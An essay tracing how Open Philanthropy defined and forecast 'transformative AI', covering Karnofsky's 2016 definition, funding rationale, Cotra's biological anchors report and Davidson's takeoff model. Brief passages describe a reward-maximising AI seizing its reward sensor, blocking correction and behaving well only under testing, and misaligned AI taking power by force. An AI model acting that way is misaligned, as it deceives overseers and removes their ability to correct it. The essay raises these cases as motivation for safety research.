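Karnofsky set aside whether AI would have human-like consciousness or emotions. An AI might do most of the world's work without feeling anything. His definitions also don't depend on whether a system is a tool or an agent, though that distinction was central to his 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute.

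Muehlhauser uses "transformative" for disasters as well as good transitions, and imagines a "reverse industrial revolution" that would return human well-being to roughly its level before industrialisation. He found no event of that kind in recorded history. By his estimate, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, but conditions later recovered. He guessed that he would start to worry seriously about a permanent reversal if a catastrophe killed at least 15%, though he called this figure somewhat arbitrary. A worldwide authoritarian government might cause a permanent reversal with far fewer deaths.

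The neutral term later proved useful to Open Philanthropy. In its *AI Program Update* (2025), the organisation renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", partly to correct misconceptions about the programme and to cover everything it hoped to support. The vast majority of the programme's funding still went towards preventing catastrophes.

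### Looser uses of the term

Other researchers adopted the term for smaller changes. Dafoe, in a research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, defined transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He quoted Karnofsky's definition but used a separate term, "revolutionary impacts", for changes on that scale. He deliberately chose a scale between Karnofsky's and the ordinary reorganisation of industries, which people were also calling "transformative".

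He acknowledged that a wider concept involved a trade-off. It would connect his field to the larger discussion of AI's effects, most of which had nothing to do with revolutions, and keep researchers alert to developments that look small but turn out to have enormous effects. But it might also distract them from the most important effects.

Dafoe's definition is also looser because it includes AI that "could lead to" radical change, whereas Open Philanthropy's requires AI that actually "precipitates" a transition. Dafoe's wording can be applied without hindsight, but it covers a great many systems, since almost any powerful technology could lead to radical change in some circumstances.

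Baobao Zhang and Dafoe described transformative AI as advanced systems with long-term impacts that "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This kept the scale of Karnofsky's definition but dropped his verb, "precipitates". But in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), their report on a survey of 2,000 American adults, they highlighted a forecast for HLMI, which they defined as machines that can do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than today's median human. Although they were interested in consequences, ability was easier to ask about in a questionnaire. Their standard is higher than Müller and Bostrom's and, like Karnofsky's, it counts only today's tasks. The median respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028.

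In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone compared these three definitions with one by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who defined transformative AI as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. They found all four somewhat ambiguous. Dafoe did not say how large a change must be to count as radical. Horowitz's definition could cover almost anything between a program that plays a video game and a superintelligence. The definitions based on past revolutions were more specific, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it was still unclear what would make a change "comparable".

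The definitions also contradict each other. A superintelligence that remade the world would be transformative by Karnofsky's definition but not by Horowitz's. AI that changed society about as much as electricity did would probably meet Dafoe's definition but would be too small a change for Karnofsky's. Outside research, the word had come to be used even more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote a 2018 White House statement that AI was already "quickly transforming American life".

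"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" proposes distinguishing technological changes by how much of society they affect. A technology can permanently change one important area, as nuclear weapons changed war. A general-purpose technology such as electricity changes many areas at once. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the nature of civilisation as a whole, and the paper calls AI that might do the same "radically transformative". It argues that all these changes are practically irreversible. In the paper's terms, Karnofsky's transformative AI is "radically transformative AI", while "transformative AI" refers to AI with effects more like electricity's, which he meant to exclude.

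Their scheme makes it easier to say how large a change one means. They admit that it does not help anyone recognise the relevant AI in advance. They can only guess which systems belong in each category, because the categories refer to changes in society and not to particular technologies.

The charge of ambiguity is plainly right about how people were using the term, but it is only partly fair to Karnofsky, because the comparison quotes his broad definition and he had written the detailed one to deal with this problem. The detailed definition is still partly ambiguous, since its science and direct conditions repeat the comparison with the two revolutions without clarifying "comparable". The jobs condition avoids the problem by using a number.

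### How large is "comparable"?

Open Philanthropy had noticed the confusion before Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper appeared in November 2019. On 1 June that year, Muehlhauser published a short note to clear it up. In his experience, most people who came across the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew Open Philanthropy's work. He thought this was understandable and partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change.

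The six measures he charted to show the true scale were life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. He used war-making capacity as a sign of technological power in general, since a society that can send bombs to the other side of the world within hours can send people and goods there just as fast.

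Muehlhauser's earlier study, which he presented as his own view and not Open Philanthropy's, contains the figures behind the chart. Average life expectancy worldwide may have varied by about five years before industrialisation. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World income per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. He cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and he expected it to add less elsewhere. An AI that cured every cancer and did nothing else would not be transformative in Open Philanthropy's sense, even though it would be one of the greatest inventions in history.

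He found no usable long-run data on happiness or social life, and the figures for energy and war cover only the leading regions of the West and East. For convenience, he assumed that the industrial revolution caused the rises that followed it, though he thought this might well be wrong. The agricultural revolution does not appear on the chart because it mostly happened before recorded history, so only one of Karnofsky's two standards of comparison has been measured.

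The chart also fits poorly with one of Karnofsky's examples. He suggested that AI might be transformative if it sped up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, but the Scientific Revolution made very little difference to Muehlhauser's measures at the time. If its benefits came later, through industry, then the AI's benefits might also take a century or more to appear.

Muehlhauser dealt with delays of this kind in a footnote. Open Philanthropy meant that by the date in its forecasts, developments in AI might have more or less "locked in" a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, not necessarily that the change would have happened by then. He compared this to the industrial revolution itself, whose effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of them were still to come. Without this clarification, a forecast of transformative AI by 2036 would seem to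 predict that the world will look completely different in that year.

Muehlhauser's note answers most of the charge about size. A reader who has seen the chart will not confuse transformative AI with better banking software, or even with a technology as important as electricity. However, Muehlhauser set no minimum for how many of the six measures would have to change, by how much or how soon. This matters little if AI's effects turn out to be far larger or far smaller than those of industrialisation. But if AI made the world five times richer within 50 years without changing life expectancy or political freedom, careful readers could disagree about whether its effects were comparable to industrialisation's.

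Counting a change once it is locked in makes it harder to tell when AI has become transformative. Saying that the industrial revolution was guaranteed by 1810 means saying that nothing likely to happen afterwards would have stopped it, and Muehlhauser, in his own study, calls such counterfactual history highly speculative in most cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test of practical irreversibility doesn't show whether a future change is locked in, because they apply it to changes that have already occurred. Someone trying to decide in 2036 whether AI had locked in a new revolution would be like an observer in 1810, who could have visited the cotton mills but would have found almost no sign of what was coming in figures for the world's average income or life expectancy.

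## Which funding decisions the definition was meant to serve

In the spring of 2016, Open Philanthropy had to plan a year's work without knowing whether anyone would ever build transformative AI. On 29 April, Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority. A week later he published the definition and, in a companion post, *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, argued for the priority. Readers learned of the decision before the definition, though staff may have had both in mind for some time.

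### Why staff wanted the term

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any record of how its staff drafted the definition. Karnofsky wrote that his forecast relied on "a large number of undocumented conversations", and the definition may have come from those conversations too.

The fullest account of the definition's purpose came five years later, in May 2021, when Cotra told Daniel Filan, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, that staff had wanted to point to whatever could make AI progress "really intensely good or intensely bad". Defining transformative AI by its consequences let them do this without first settling whether it would be a single program or many systems spread through the economy. It also let them set aside questions that kept coming up but had little to do with AI's effect on the world, such as what would happen if a machine had no feelings or could not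 love.

Cotra joined two months after the definition appeared, so her account of its origins is second-hand and retrospective. It fits the 2016 post, in which Karnofsky set aside consciousness and emotions, but it may also reflect how staff had come to use the term by 2021.

Filan asked whether a definition that doesn't describe the program itself is too vague to plan with. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback. She said that when staff thought about strategy, they used more specific pictures, often of a deep learning model, or a group of similar ones, that could automate a great many tasks. On her account, the definition described what Open Philanthropy cared about, but staff needed something narrower to decide how to act.

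### Ranking AI against other causes

Of the organisation's three criteria, importance did the most to put AI ahead. Karnofsky thought the stakes were "qualitatively higher" than in any American policy issue his staff had looked at. He thought they would still be higher after discounting for odds such as a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years".

He gave no figures, but an example shows how large the difference has to be. Suppose the best outcome of a policy cause is worth $200 billion a year and the cause is certain to be relevant. If AI has only a 10% chance of being relevant, its best outcome must be worth at least $2 trillion a year ($200 billion ÷ 0.1) to match that. If the chance is 1%, it must be worth at least $20 trillion a year, about a quarter of what the world economy produced in 2016. Neither figure is large compared with the gains from the industrial revolution,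 which eventually made the world many times richer.

This calculation leaves out how much a funder can change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign has a 5% chance of winning the $200 billion policy, for an expected value of $10 billion a year, and that the difference between AI going well and going badly is worth $20 trillion a year. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, the funder's work must raise the chance of a good outcome by half a percentage point to be worth as much as the campaign, since 0.1 × 0.005 × $20 trillion is $10 billion. If it has a 1% chance of arriving, the required increase is five percentage points. Nobody knew whether a few million dollars of grants could achieve either increase, so the ranking depended on tractability as well as the size of the stakes.

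Karnofsky also compared AI with other developments he thought might transform the world, such as cheap clean energy. He did not think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years. The main exception was pandemics, which Open Philanthropy was already working on. AI seemed unusual to him because the field was moving fast, a few more breakthroughs might be enough to make it transformative, and he could not name a clear obstacle. Strong progress in AI might also speed up several of the other developments.

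Karnofsky had been less sure that the cause was neglected. In Open Philanthropy's account of his changes of mind, he later recalled fearing that *Superintelligence* had attracted so much attention that others had already filled the gap. In 2015 he hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey the field. By the following spring, Karnofsky knew of only one other very large private funder, Elon Musk, who was concentrating on OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Few organisations worked on the risks, and their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers.

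### The forecast for 2036

Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and called this view moderately robust. He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put the chance at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. He gave no upper limit and no most likely date, and he thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

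In making his forecast, Karnofsky put much more weight on detailed discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, than on surveys. By both the median and the mean, the leading AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years. But Karnofsky suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Their answers might be too optimistic because enthusiasts are more likely to reply, or too pessimistic because respondents had extrapolated from past progress and overlooked the money now entering the field, such as the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had committed.

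They discussed whether AI would need a separate insight for each kind of intellectual work or whether a few general methods would do for most of it. The field's history supported the first view, but deep learning's results had begun to support the second. In an image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. Researchers had also applied deep learning successfully to speech, Go and Atari games. Karnofsky thought that one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI.

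The advisers were also writing a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and researchers had not managed to reproduce. Open Philanthropy brought them together with three other early-career researchers, and the six continued to refine the list. It did not seem especially long, several problems might have the same solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could identify several steps that slow experiments and regulators were bound to delay. Taken together, the subjective estimates of the people working on the list implied a chance of 10% or more.

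The forecast therefore depended heavily on the judgement of six people near the start of their careers, and on a list that outsiders could not examine. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three main advisers were close friends and not a representative sample, that the group might have missed many problems, and that he did not expect the post to convince outsiders. But the claim was modest, since anyone who rejected it had to be more than 90% sure that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036, and he had found no good argument for that much confidence.

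### Pascal's mugging

A Pascal's mugging is an argument in which a tiny chance of a huge payoff dictates the choice. Karnofsky had rejected such arguments in 2012. He recalls in Open Philanthropy's account that most of the Singularity Institute's supporters he met argued that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity". The Institute itself opposed this reasoning.

Karnofsky thought the 2016 case was different because his estimate came from an investigation that could have led him to a chance well below 10%, had the list of open problems been longer and more varied or the advisers' estimates lower. He also thought he could distinguish a 10% chance from smaller ones. For example, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to the arrival of an extremely effective drug against many kinds of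 cancer.

These are good reasons to think that the chance of transformative AI arriving was not negligible, but they don't cover the other things that must happen before a grant does any good. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in time and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody funds work on the risks. If the funder's work has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing that catastrophe, the funder has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe overall. That might still be worth the money, but the argument for it would be closer to the kind Karnofsky distrusted than the 10% forecast for transformative AI suggests.

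### Why 20 years

In its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy had written only about AI that might arrive "some time this century". Karnofsky chose 20 years because he thought a philanthropist should treat that timeframe as urgent. Philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results, especially when it helps new organisations and fields of research grow. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but with a lower priority.

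The horizon also affected tractability, which had long been his biggest reservation. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done now would be irrelevant. That argument is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that some work was worth doing no matter when transformative AI arrived.

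One of his examples was a system that learns by maximising a reward, such as the score in a video game. A far more capable system with access to the outside world might find that it could permanently set the sensor that reports the reward to its maximum and prevent anyone from changing it back. It might behave well in testing and find this strategy only after its release. Researchers could start looking for designs that avoid the problem without waiting for such a system to exist.

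The early date therefore strengthened the case for AI by making the cause more important and present work more likely to be relevant. Using the forecast for both judgements is legitimate, but an error in it would distort both in the same direction.

Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, explained that staff had begun to name the year 2036 because they did not want to "always be saying 20 years later" as time passed. Dewey was by then the programme officer for AI, and he tested possible grants by asking whether they would help if someone developed AGI within about 20 years. Although he had opened his talk with transformative AI, his test used AGI, a milestone defined by ability. This supports Cotra's remark that staff needed something more specific when they made plans.

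Cotra told Filan that the most important question for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. She called the exact year "a little arbitrary". If the chance was that high, Open Philanthropy would give AI a larger share of its funding for risks to humanity's survival, and give those risks a larger share of its total funding. It could also fund more specific work, because staff might already know which institutions would develop transformative AI and roughly how they would train it. A convincing case for an early date would also help recruit other people.

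Filan then asked what would change if there were a plausible case for transformative AI in 40 to 80 years and none for an earlier date. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy would care more about broad efforts with slow returns, such as working with high school students, influencing political parties or teaching people to reason better. It would talk much less about AI, because it would have fewer specific things to ask people to do. The right people to approach would be "people whose kids might be AI researchers in 25, 30 years" rather than machine learning students.

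In her example, the definition and the stakes stay the same, but changing the date leads to completely different grants. Without a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, a funder who accepts that it would be hugely important still knows very little about what to fund.

### Spending senior staff time

Karnofsky described AI as a larger "bet" than any other focus area that year, measured in senior staff time. Open Philanthropy had more money than people able to spend it well, and he saw few AI grants it could make quickly. By default he would have preferred causes with plenty of projects ready for funding.

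Dewey worked on AI full-time, and two generalists, Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead, spent a significant part of their time on it. In the plan for 2016, Karnofsky expected "major opportunity costs", because the generalists would have less time to choose causes and improve estimates of cost-effectiveness. He set no goal for scientific research, partly for this reason and partly because the new scientific advisers had not yet arrived.

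AI was Open Philanthropy's biggest bet, but the $11 million it recommended for AI that year was less than it recommended for biosecurity (just over $21 million), criminal justice reform (about $20 million) or farm animal welfare (about $15 million).

Karnofsky reported afterwards that the work on AI had not required staff to cut or suspend "any other top-priority work". But staff spent less time than planned on comparing the cost-effectiveness of different grants, because the AI work and the separation from GiveWell had both taken up some of their time.

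In 2026, Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI that year and that staff time was still the main thing preventing it from doing more. It has also set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years.

### Lesser effects of AI

The definition also helped staff decide which AI developments to treat as secondary. Karnofsky thought self-driving cars might spread soon, better image and speech recognition could change surveillance, and automation could have major economic effects. All of these might matter even if they fell far short of a new industrial revolution. He was interested in them and saw any help with them as a side benefit, but if his views were right, most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI.

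The size of the change does not explain all of Karnofsky's priorities. AI able to do most of the world's full-time jobs would be transformative under the jobs condition, and an obvious danger is that people would lose their livelihoods. Karnofsky still ranked misuse and accidents above unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually, giving society time to respond, and to be less extreme and somewhat less neglected. The deciding factor was whether the harm could be a global catastrophe, which the definition does not mention.

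The organisation has since taken up some of what Karnofsky left aside. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving issued a *Request for Proposals* offering $10–30 million for work on health and prosperity in a world that AI has transformed. It invited projects on effects that would be "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous", such as the loss of outsourcing jobs in poorer countries. Ten years after Karnofsky defined transformative AI, the vast majority of the organisation's work on health, science and economic growth still did not focus on that possibility, as the request acknowledged.

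### Importance by definition

The broad definition guarantees that transformative AI is important, because it includes only AI that changes the world about as much as industrialisation did. The argument for funding therefore has to come from evidence on other questions, mainly whether such AI is likely to arrive soon and whether grants can affect what happens when it does. Karnofsky's reasoning allowed for this, since he discounted the stakes by the probability of arrival and worried openly about tractability.

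His forecast used the detailed definition, but the enormous stakes come from the broad one. If AI that meets the detailed definition has an 80% chance of also meeting the broad one, a 10% forecast for the first becomes 8% for the second, which barely affects the ranking. A looser definition could widen the gap much more. Someone might give a 50% chance to AI that causes "radical changes" in Dafoe's sense, then argue as if there were a 50% chance of a new industrial revolution.

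Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, accepted that AI might change the world as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, but questioned whether this was a good enough reason to work on it. He argued that what matters is leverage, which means a funder needs to find something that could go either way and whose good or bad effects will foreseeably last far into the future. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well might have had no idea how to benefit people today.

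Karnofsky had partly anticipated this by also claiming that AI had an unusually large gap between its best and worst imaginable outcomes. He was also mainly trying to prevent catastrophes, which may be easier to target than improving a whole transition. But both points need evidence beyond the definition. Garfinkel considered whether AI might do lasting damage by making war more likely, locking in bad decisions or causing accidents. He found the published arguments for worrying about these risks were not decisive. He was still fairly optimistic about work on AI, because no other cause offered a sure way to improve the distant future and probably fewer than 100 people were working on AI's very long-term effects.

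The forecast also does not give the probability of any particular danger. Karnofsky wrote that a globally catastrophic accident "only makes sense for certain kinds of AI". He had in mind a highly intelligent system that acts on its own in pursuit of the wrong goal. An AI that designed a revolutionary source of energy and left people to build it could be transformative without posing that danger, although someone might misuse the technology. He thought catastrophic accidents were not very likely overall, because people would take precautions, but might be likely enough to matter a great deal.

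Nearly three quarters of Open Philanthropy's 2016 AI grant money went to two academic centres, in Berkeley and Montreal, for technical safety research, which Karnofsky valued mainly as a way to prevent accidents. A 10% chance of transformative AI does not imply a 10% chance of the situation in which that research would be most useful. Karnofsky also thought the research might help indirectly with misuse, because if researchers found that accidents were easy to prevent, people could turn their attention to misuse. If accidents proved hard to prevent, the research would be all the more valuable.

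### The echo chamber

Karnofsky worried that he and his colleagues were in an "echo chamber". He had met his closest technical advisers through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning. Many of those already working on AI risk belonged to it too. But Alexander Berger, now the organisation's chief executive, was "a bit skeptical" of the focus on AI when he arrived, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

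To test their views, staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and made a particular effort to include sceptics. By the time Karnofsky wrote, they had spoken with 25, about three quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior researchers in industry. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, and staff came away slightly more positive about the cause.

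This is only weak reassurance. A few prominent researchers who staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards people who were at least open to the idea. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the subject. Karnofsky had discounted the surveys because respondents seemed to answer without much thought, and the same objection applies to a researcher who finds the concern about AI risk reasonable after a short conversation. Garfinkel later noted that sceptical AI researchers seldom take the time to read the arguments and explain their disagreements in detail, so people who work on AI risk cannot rely on them to point out mistakes.

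## Economic growth as the test: the biological anchors report

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast relied on private conversations and on a list of open problems that outsiders could not examine. Cotra later worked out dates from a calculation that anyone could check, in *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which is more than 200 pages long with its appendices. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she worked on the report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it online that September. She released it as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux".

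### Tenfold growth

Cotra kept the comparison with the industrial revolution and quantified it, in a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. By analogy with this tenfold acceleration, she defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. The economy was growing at 2–3% a year when she wrote, so such software would have to raise growth to 20–30%.

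In her interview with Filan, Cotra gave the same threshold in doubling times. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it double every two and a half years. An economy that doubles in 25 years grows 2.8% a year (2^(1/25) ≈ 1.028), and one that doubles in 2.5 years grows 32% a year (2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.32). After 25 years, the first economy is twice its original size, while the second has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times its original size.

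Cotra told a reader that the 30% cut-off was arbitrary, and that she would bet on growth reaching about 10% a year before it reached 30%. METR lists other definitions of advanced AI that require 10% growth in world output or $100 billion in profits. Those profits would be about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so a company could earn them while the economy grew at its usual rate. The choice between 10% and 30% growth matters a great deal if growth settles between the two, but little if it soon passes both.

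Cotra's threshold, though arbitrary, settles cases that the 2016 definition leaves open. If AI made the world five times richer within 50 years, readers of Muehlhauser's note could disagree about whether that was comparable to industrialisation. It would clearly fall short of Cotra's threshold, because it works out at 3.3% growth a year. Her definition still focuses on consequences, since it doesn't matter what kind of software causes the growth. Forecasters can also compare it with economic data. For example, *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* uses a model of long-run growth to estimate when output would start doubling within four years, and gives a median date of 2037.

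The number also sets a much higher bar than the phrase it replaced. By Muehlhauser's figures, average income grew about 33-fold in the two centuries after 1800. At 32% a year, an economy grows that much in 13 years. If AI made everyone 33 times richer over a century, it would match the industrial revolution's effect on income in half the time, yet income per person would grow by an average of only 3.6% a year. Karnofsky would presumably have called that transformative. He also had in mind AI that gives a government inescapable surveillance powers, which might do nothing for growth or even reduce it. Cotra matched the proportion by which growth sped up, which is only one way a transition can be comparable to industrialisation.

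Cotra's definition requires that the software make economic growth ten times faster, assuming that people use it wherever they could profit from doing so. If governments banned a system that could do most jobs and make the economy grow by 30% a year, it would still count as transformative, even though the growth never happened. This makes the test partly hypothetical. People soon dropped the condition. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, gives her definition as AI that "drives" growth of about 20–30% a year. Read literally, that requires actual growth, which would come later than the ability to cause it, if it came at all.

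### From growth back to ability

Cotra's calculation gives the probability that, by a given year, some developer could afford to train a single model that would cause the required growth if people ran many copies of it. It does not forecast growth itself.

Cotra had in mind a trained model like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, but general enough to automate a wide variety of work. This is more concrete than the definition of transformative AI, which Filan later suggested was too vague about the software. Cotra called the model a proxy. Transformative AI might arrive earlier if a collection of specialised models had the same effect, or later if developers could pay for the computation but lacked the right training data.

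To decide how capable the model had to be, Cotra imagined a virtual human who could do the range of things a remote worker does, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She believed that introducing such a system in 2020 would cause tenfold growth, and that a far less capable one would not. The virtual human is close to the older milestones of HLMI and AGI, though she allowed for a model that was somewhat less capable than a person overall and much better at some things.

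Muehlhauser had been inclined to give little weight to forecasts based on the brain's computation. Earlier forecasts of this kind, from writers such as Ray Kurzweil in the 1990s, tended to expect AGI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out most of the computation required. A computer powerful enough to run a human mind is useless without the right program, and developers have to search for that program by training.

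Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated how much computation the brain does. His central estimate is based on synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to roughly one to ten floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so processing inside neurons would change the total much only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much computation as each synapse. Carlsmith looked at many other places where the brain might do more computation and found most of them implausible, though critics argue that so impressive an organ must be doing more somewhere.

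Cotra then adjusted the figure twice. A transformative model would not need every human ability, so it might be ten times smaller than the brain. But human engineers usually do worse than evolution (cameras, for example, are worse than eyes), and she thought this might make the model about a hundred times larger. Together, the adjustments gave a model ten times the size of the brain.

The hard part was estimating how much computation it would take to train such a model. Cotra used six assumptions, which she called anchors. Three of them depend on how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Training takes millions of times more computation if this takes years, as it might for running a research programme, than if it takes a second. The table gives her median estimates of the computation needed with 2020 methods, as a reader reports them in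 *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model judged over seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model judged over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
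| Long horizon | A brain-sized model judged over weeks to decades | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor's estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ in 32 years, which is about 10⁹ seconds. Epoch AI notes in a guide to the report that Google trained its model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than this unadjusted estimate, yet nobody thought PaLM had made the world economy grow ten times faster. Cotra multiplied the estimate by 10,000 but still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. She gave the three brain-sized models 65% between them and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. When she combined them, the highest plausible amount of computation was about 10²²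 times the lowest.

She then projected when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two or three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Her projections gave about an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 for transformative AI in general.

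Economic growth plays almost no part in the report's method. Epoch AI suspects in a footnote that Cotra would have used the same anchors for somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. That seems right, since nearly every step could also be used to forecast HLMI, and lowering the growth threshold from 30% to 15% would not obviously change any number in the calculation. The threshold enters only through Cotra's judgement that a virtual human would be enough to reach it. Karnofsky had done something similar in 2016, when he defined transformative AI by its consequences and then applied the definition using conditions about what AI could do.

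### Growth may come too late

A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe has a more basic reason to doubt that growth is the right thing to watch. If Bostrom is right that AI could become dangerous while still in its developer's lab, the catastrophe might come before growth has changed at all.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the AI 2027 scenario, made a similar criticism of using gross domestic product (GDP) to measure AI's progress. He called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. But instead of transformative AI, he wanted to use her method to forecast the "point of no return", after which it is too late to change how things turn out. That date is what a funder most needs to know, but the point is harder to recognise than a change in growth because people might pass it without noticing.

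Open Philanthropy took up the problem in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which extended Cotra's method. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from significant to overwhelmingly powerful. Davidson distinguished a capabilities takeoff, a rise in what AI systems can do, from an impact takeoff, a rise in their effect on the world. He used the 2016 definition to mark the end of an impact takeoff and gave tenfold growth as an example of what would meet it.

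Davidson described how AI's impact could be either slower or more abrupt than the improvement in its abilities. AI might quickly learn to do nearly everything, while regulations and safety concerns held back its use for decades. Or regulations might prevent almost any economic effect until AI with the wrong goals suddenly took power by force. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, or about 3% of world output.

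Davidson still found growth useful. GDP tends to correlate with military power, technological progress and the total amount a civilisation can produce. He expected growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or a few other possible breakthroughs, so if growth sped up and nobody could find another compelling cause, it would be reasonable to credit AI. Attribution could still be difficult. Suppose growth jumps because of cheap fusion power, and the engineers who designed the reactors used AI at every stage but made the key discovery themselves. Statisticians could measure the jump precisely and still not know how much of it to attribute to AI.

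Davidson measured an impact takeoff by the time it takes growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate of 3%, and 20% because he expected people to struggle to keep up with events at that speed. Another measure, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, compares successive doublings of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Davidson calculated that, since 1100, no doubling had been more than 2.7 times as fast as the one before it. Going from a doubling time of 25 years to 2.5 years in a single step would therefore be far outside the historical record, though two or three smaller steps would be enough to reach 2.5 years.

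Growth can also lag behind ability because production needs physical inputs, such as the bricks and land for a house. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of equipment and the level of technology stay the same. Whether this would pass Cotra's test depends on how quickly output rises. A fourfold rise over five years averages 32% growth a year, but over 20 years it averages only 7%. Output could rise further once AI had improved the technology or people had built more equipment.

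For these reasons, Davidson put more emphasis on ability. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably adapt its workplace to the AI, and could do so within a year if it made this a priority. He mostly ignored the cost of running the AI, because renting enough computation to match a brain already cost only about $10 an hour.

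This closely resembles Karnofsky's jobs condition, which also weighted tasks by wages and tied them to a particular year. Davidson added the rule about adapting the workplace, which excludes AI that could do a job only after years of reorganisation. But he admitted that most of his measures of ability were "not straightforwardly measurable". Growth is easier to measure because governments publish it regularly, but it may change only after the important events. He thought an impact takeoff was probably more important and a capabilities takeoff easier to forecast.

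### How the forecast fared

In 2020, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15%, with a median of about 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander, who first reviewed the report in 2022, writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that she moved the median to 2040 in 2022. By February 2026, he thought that a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible and that most current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

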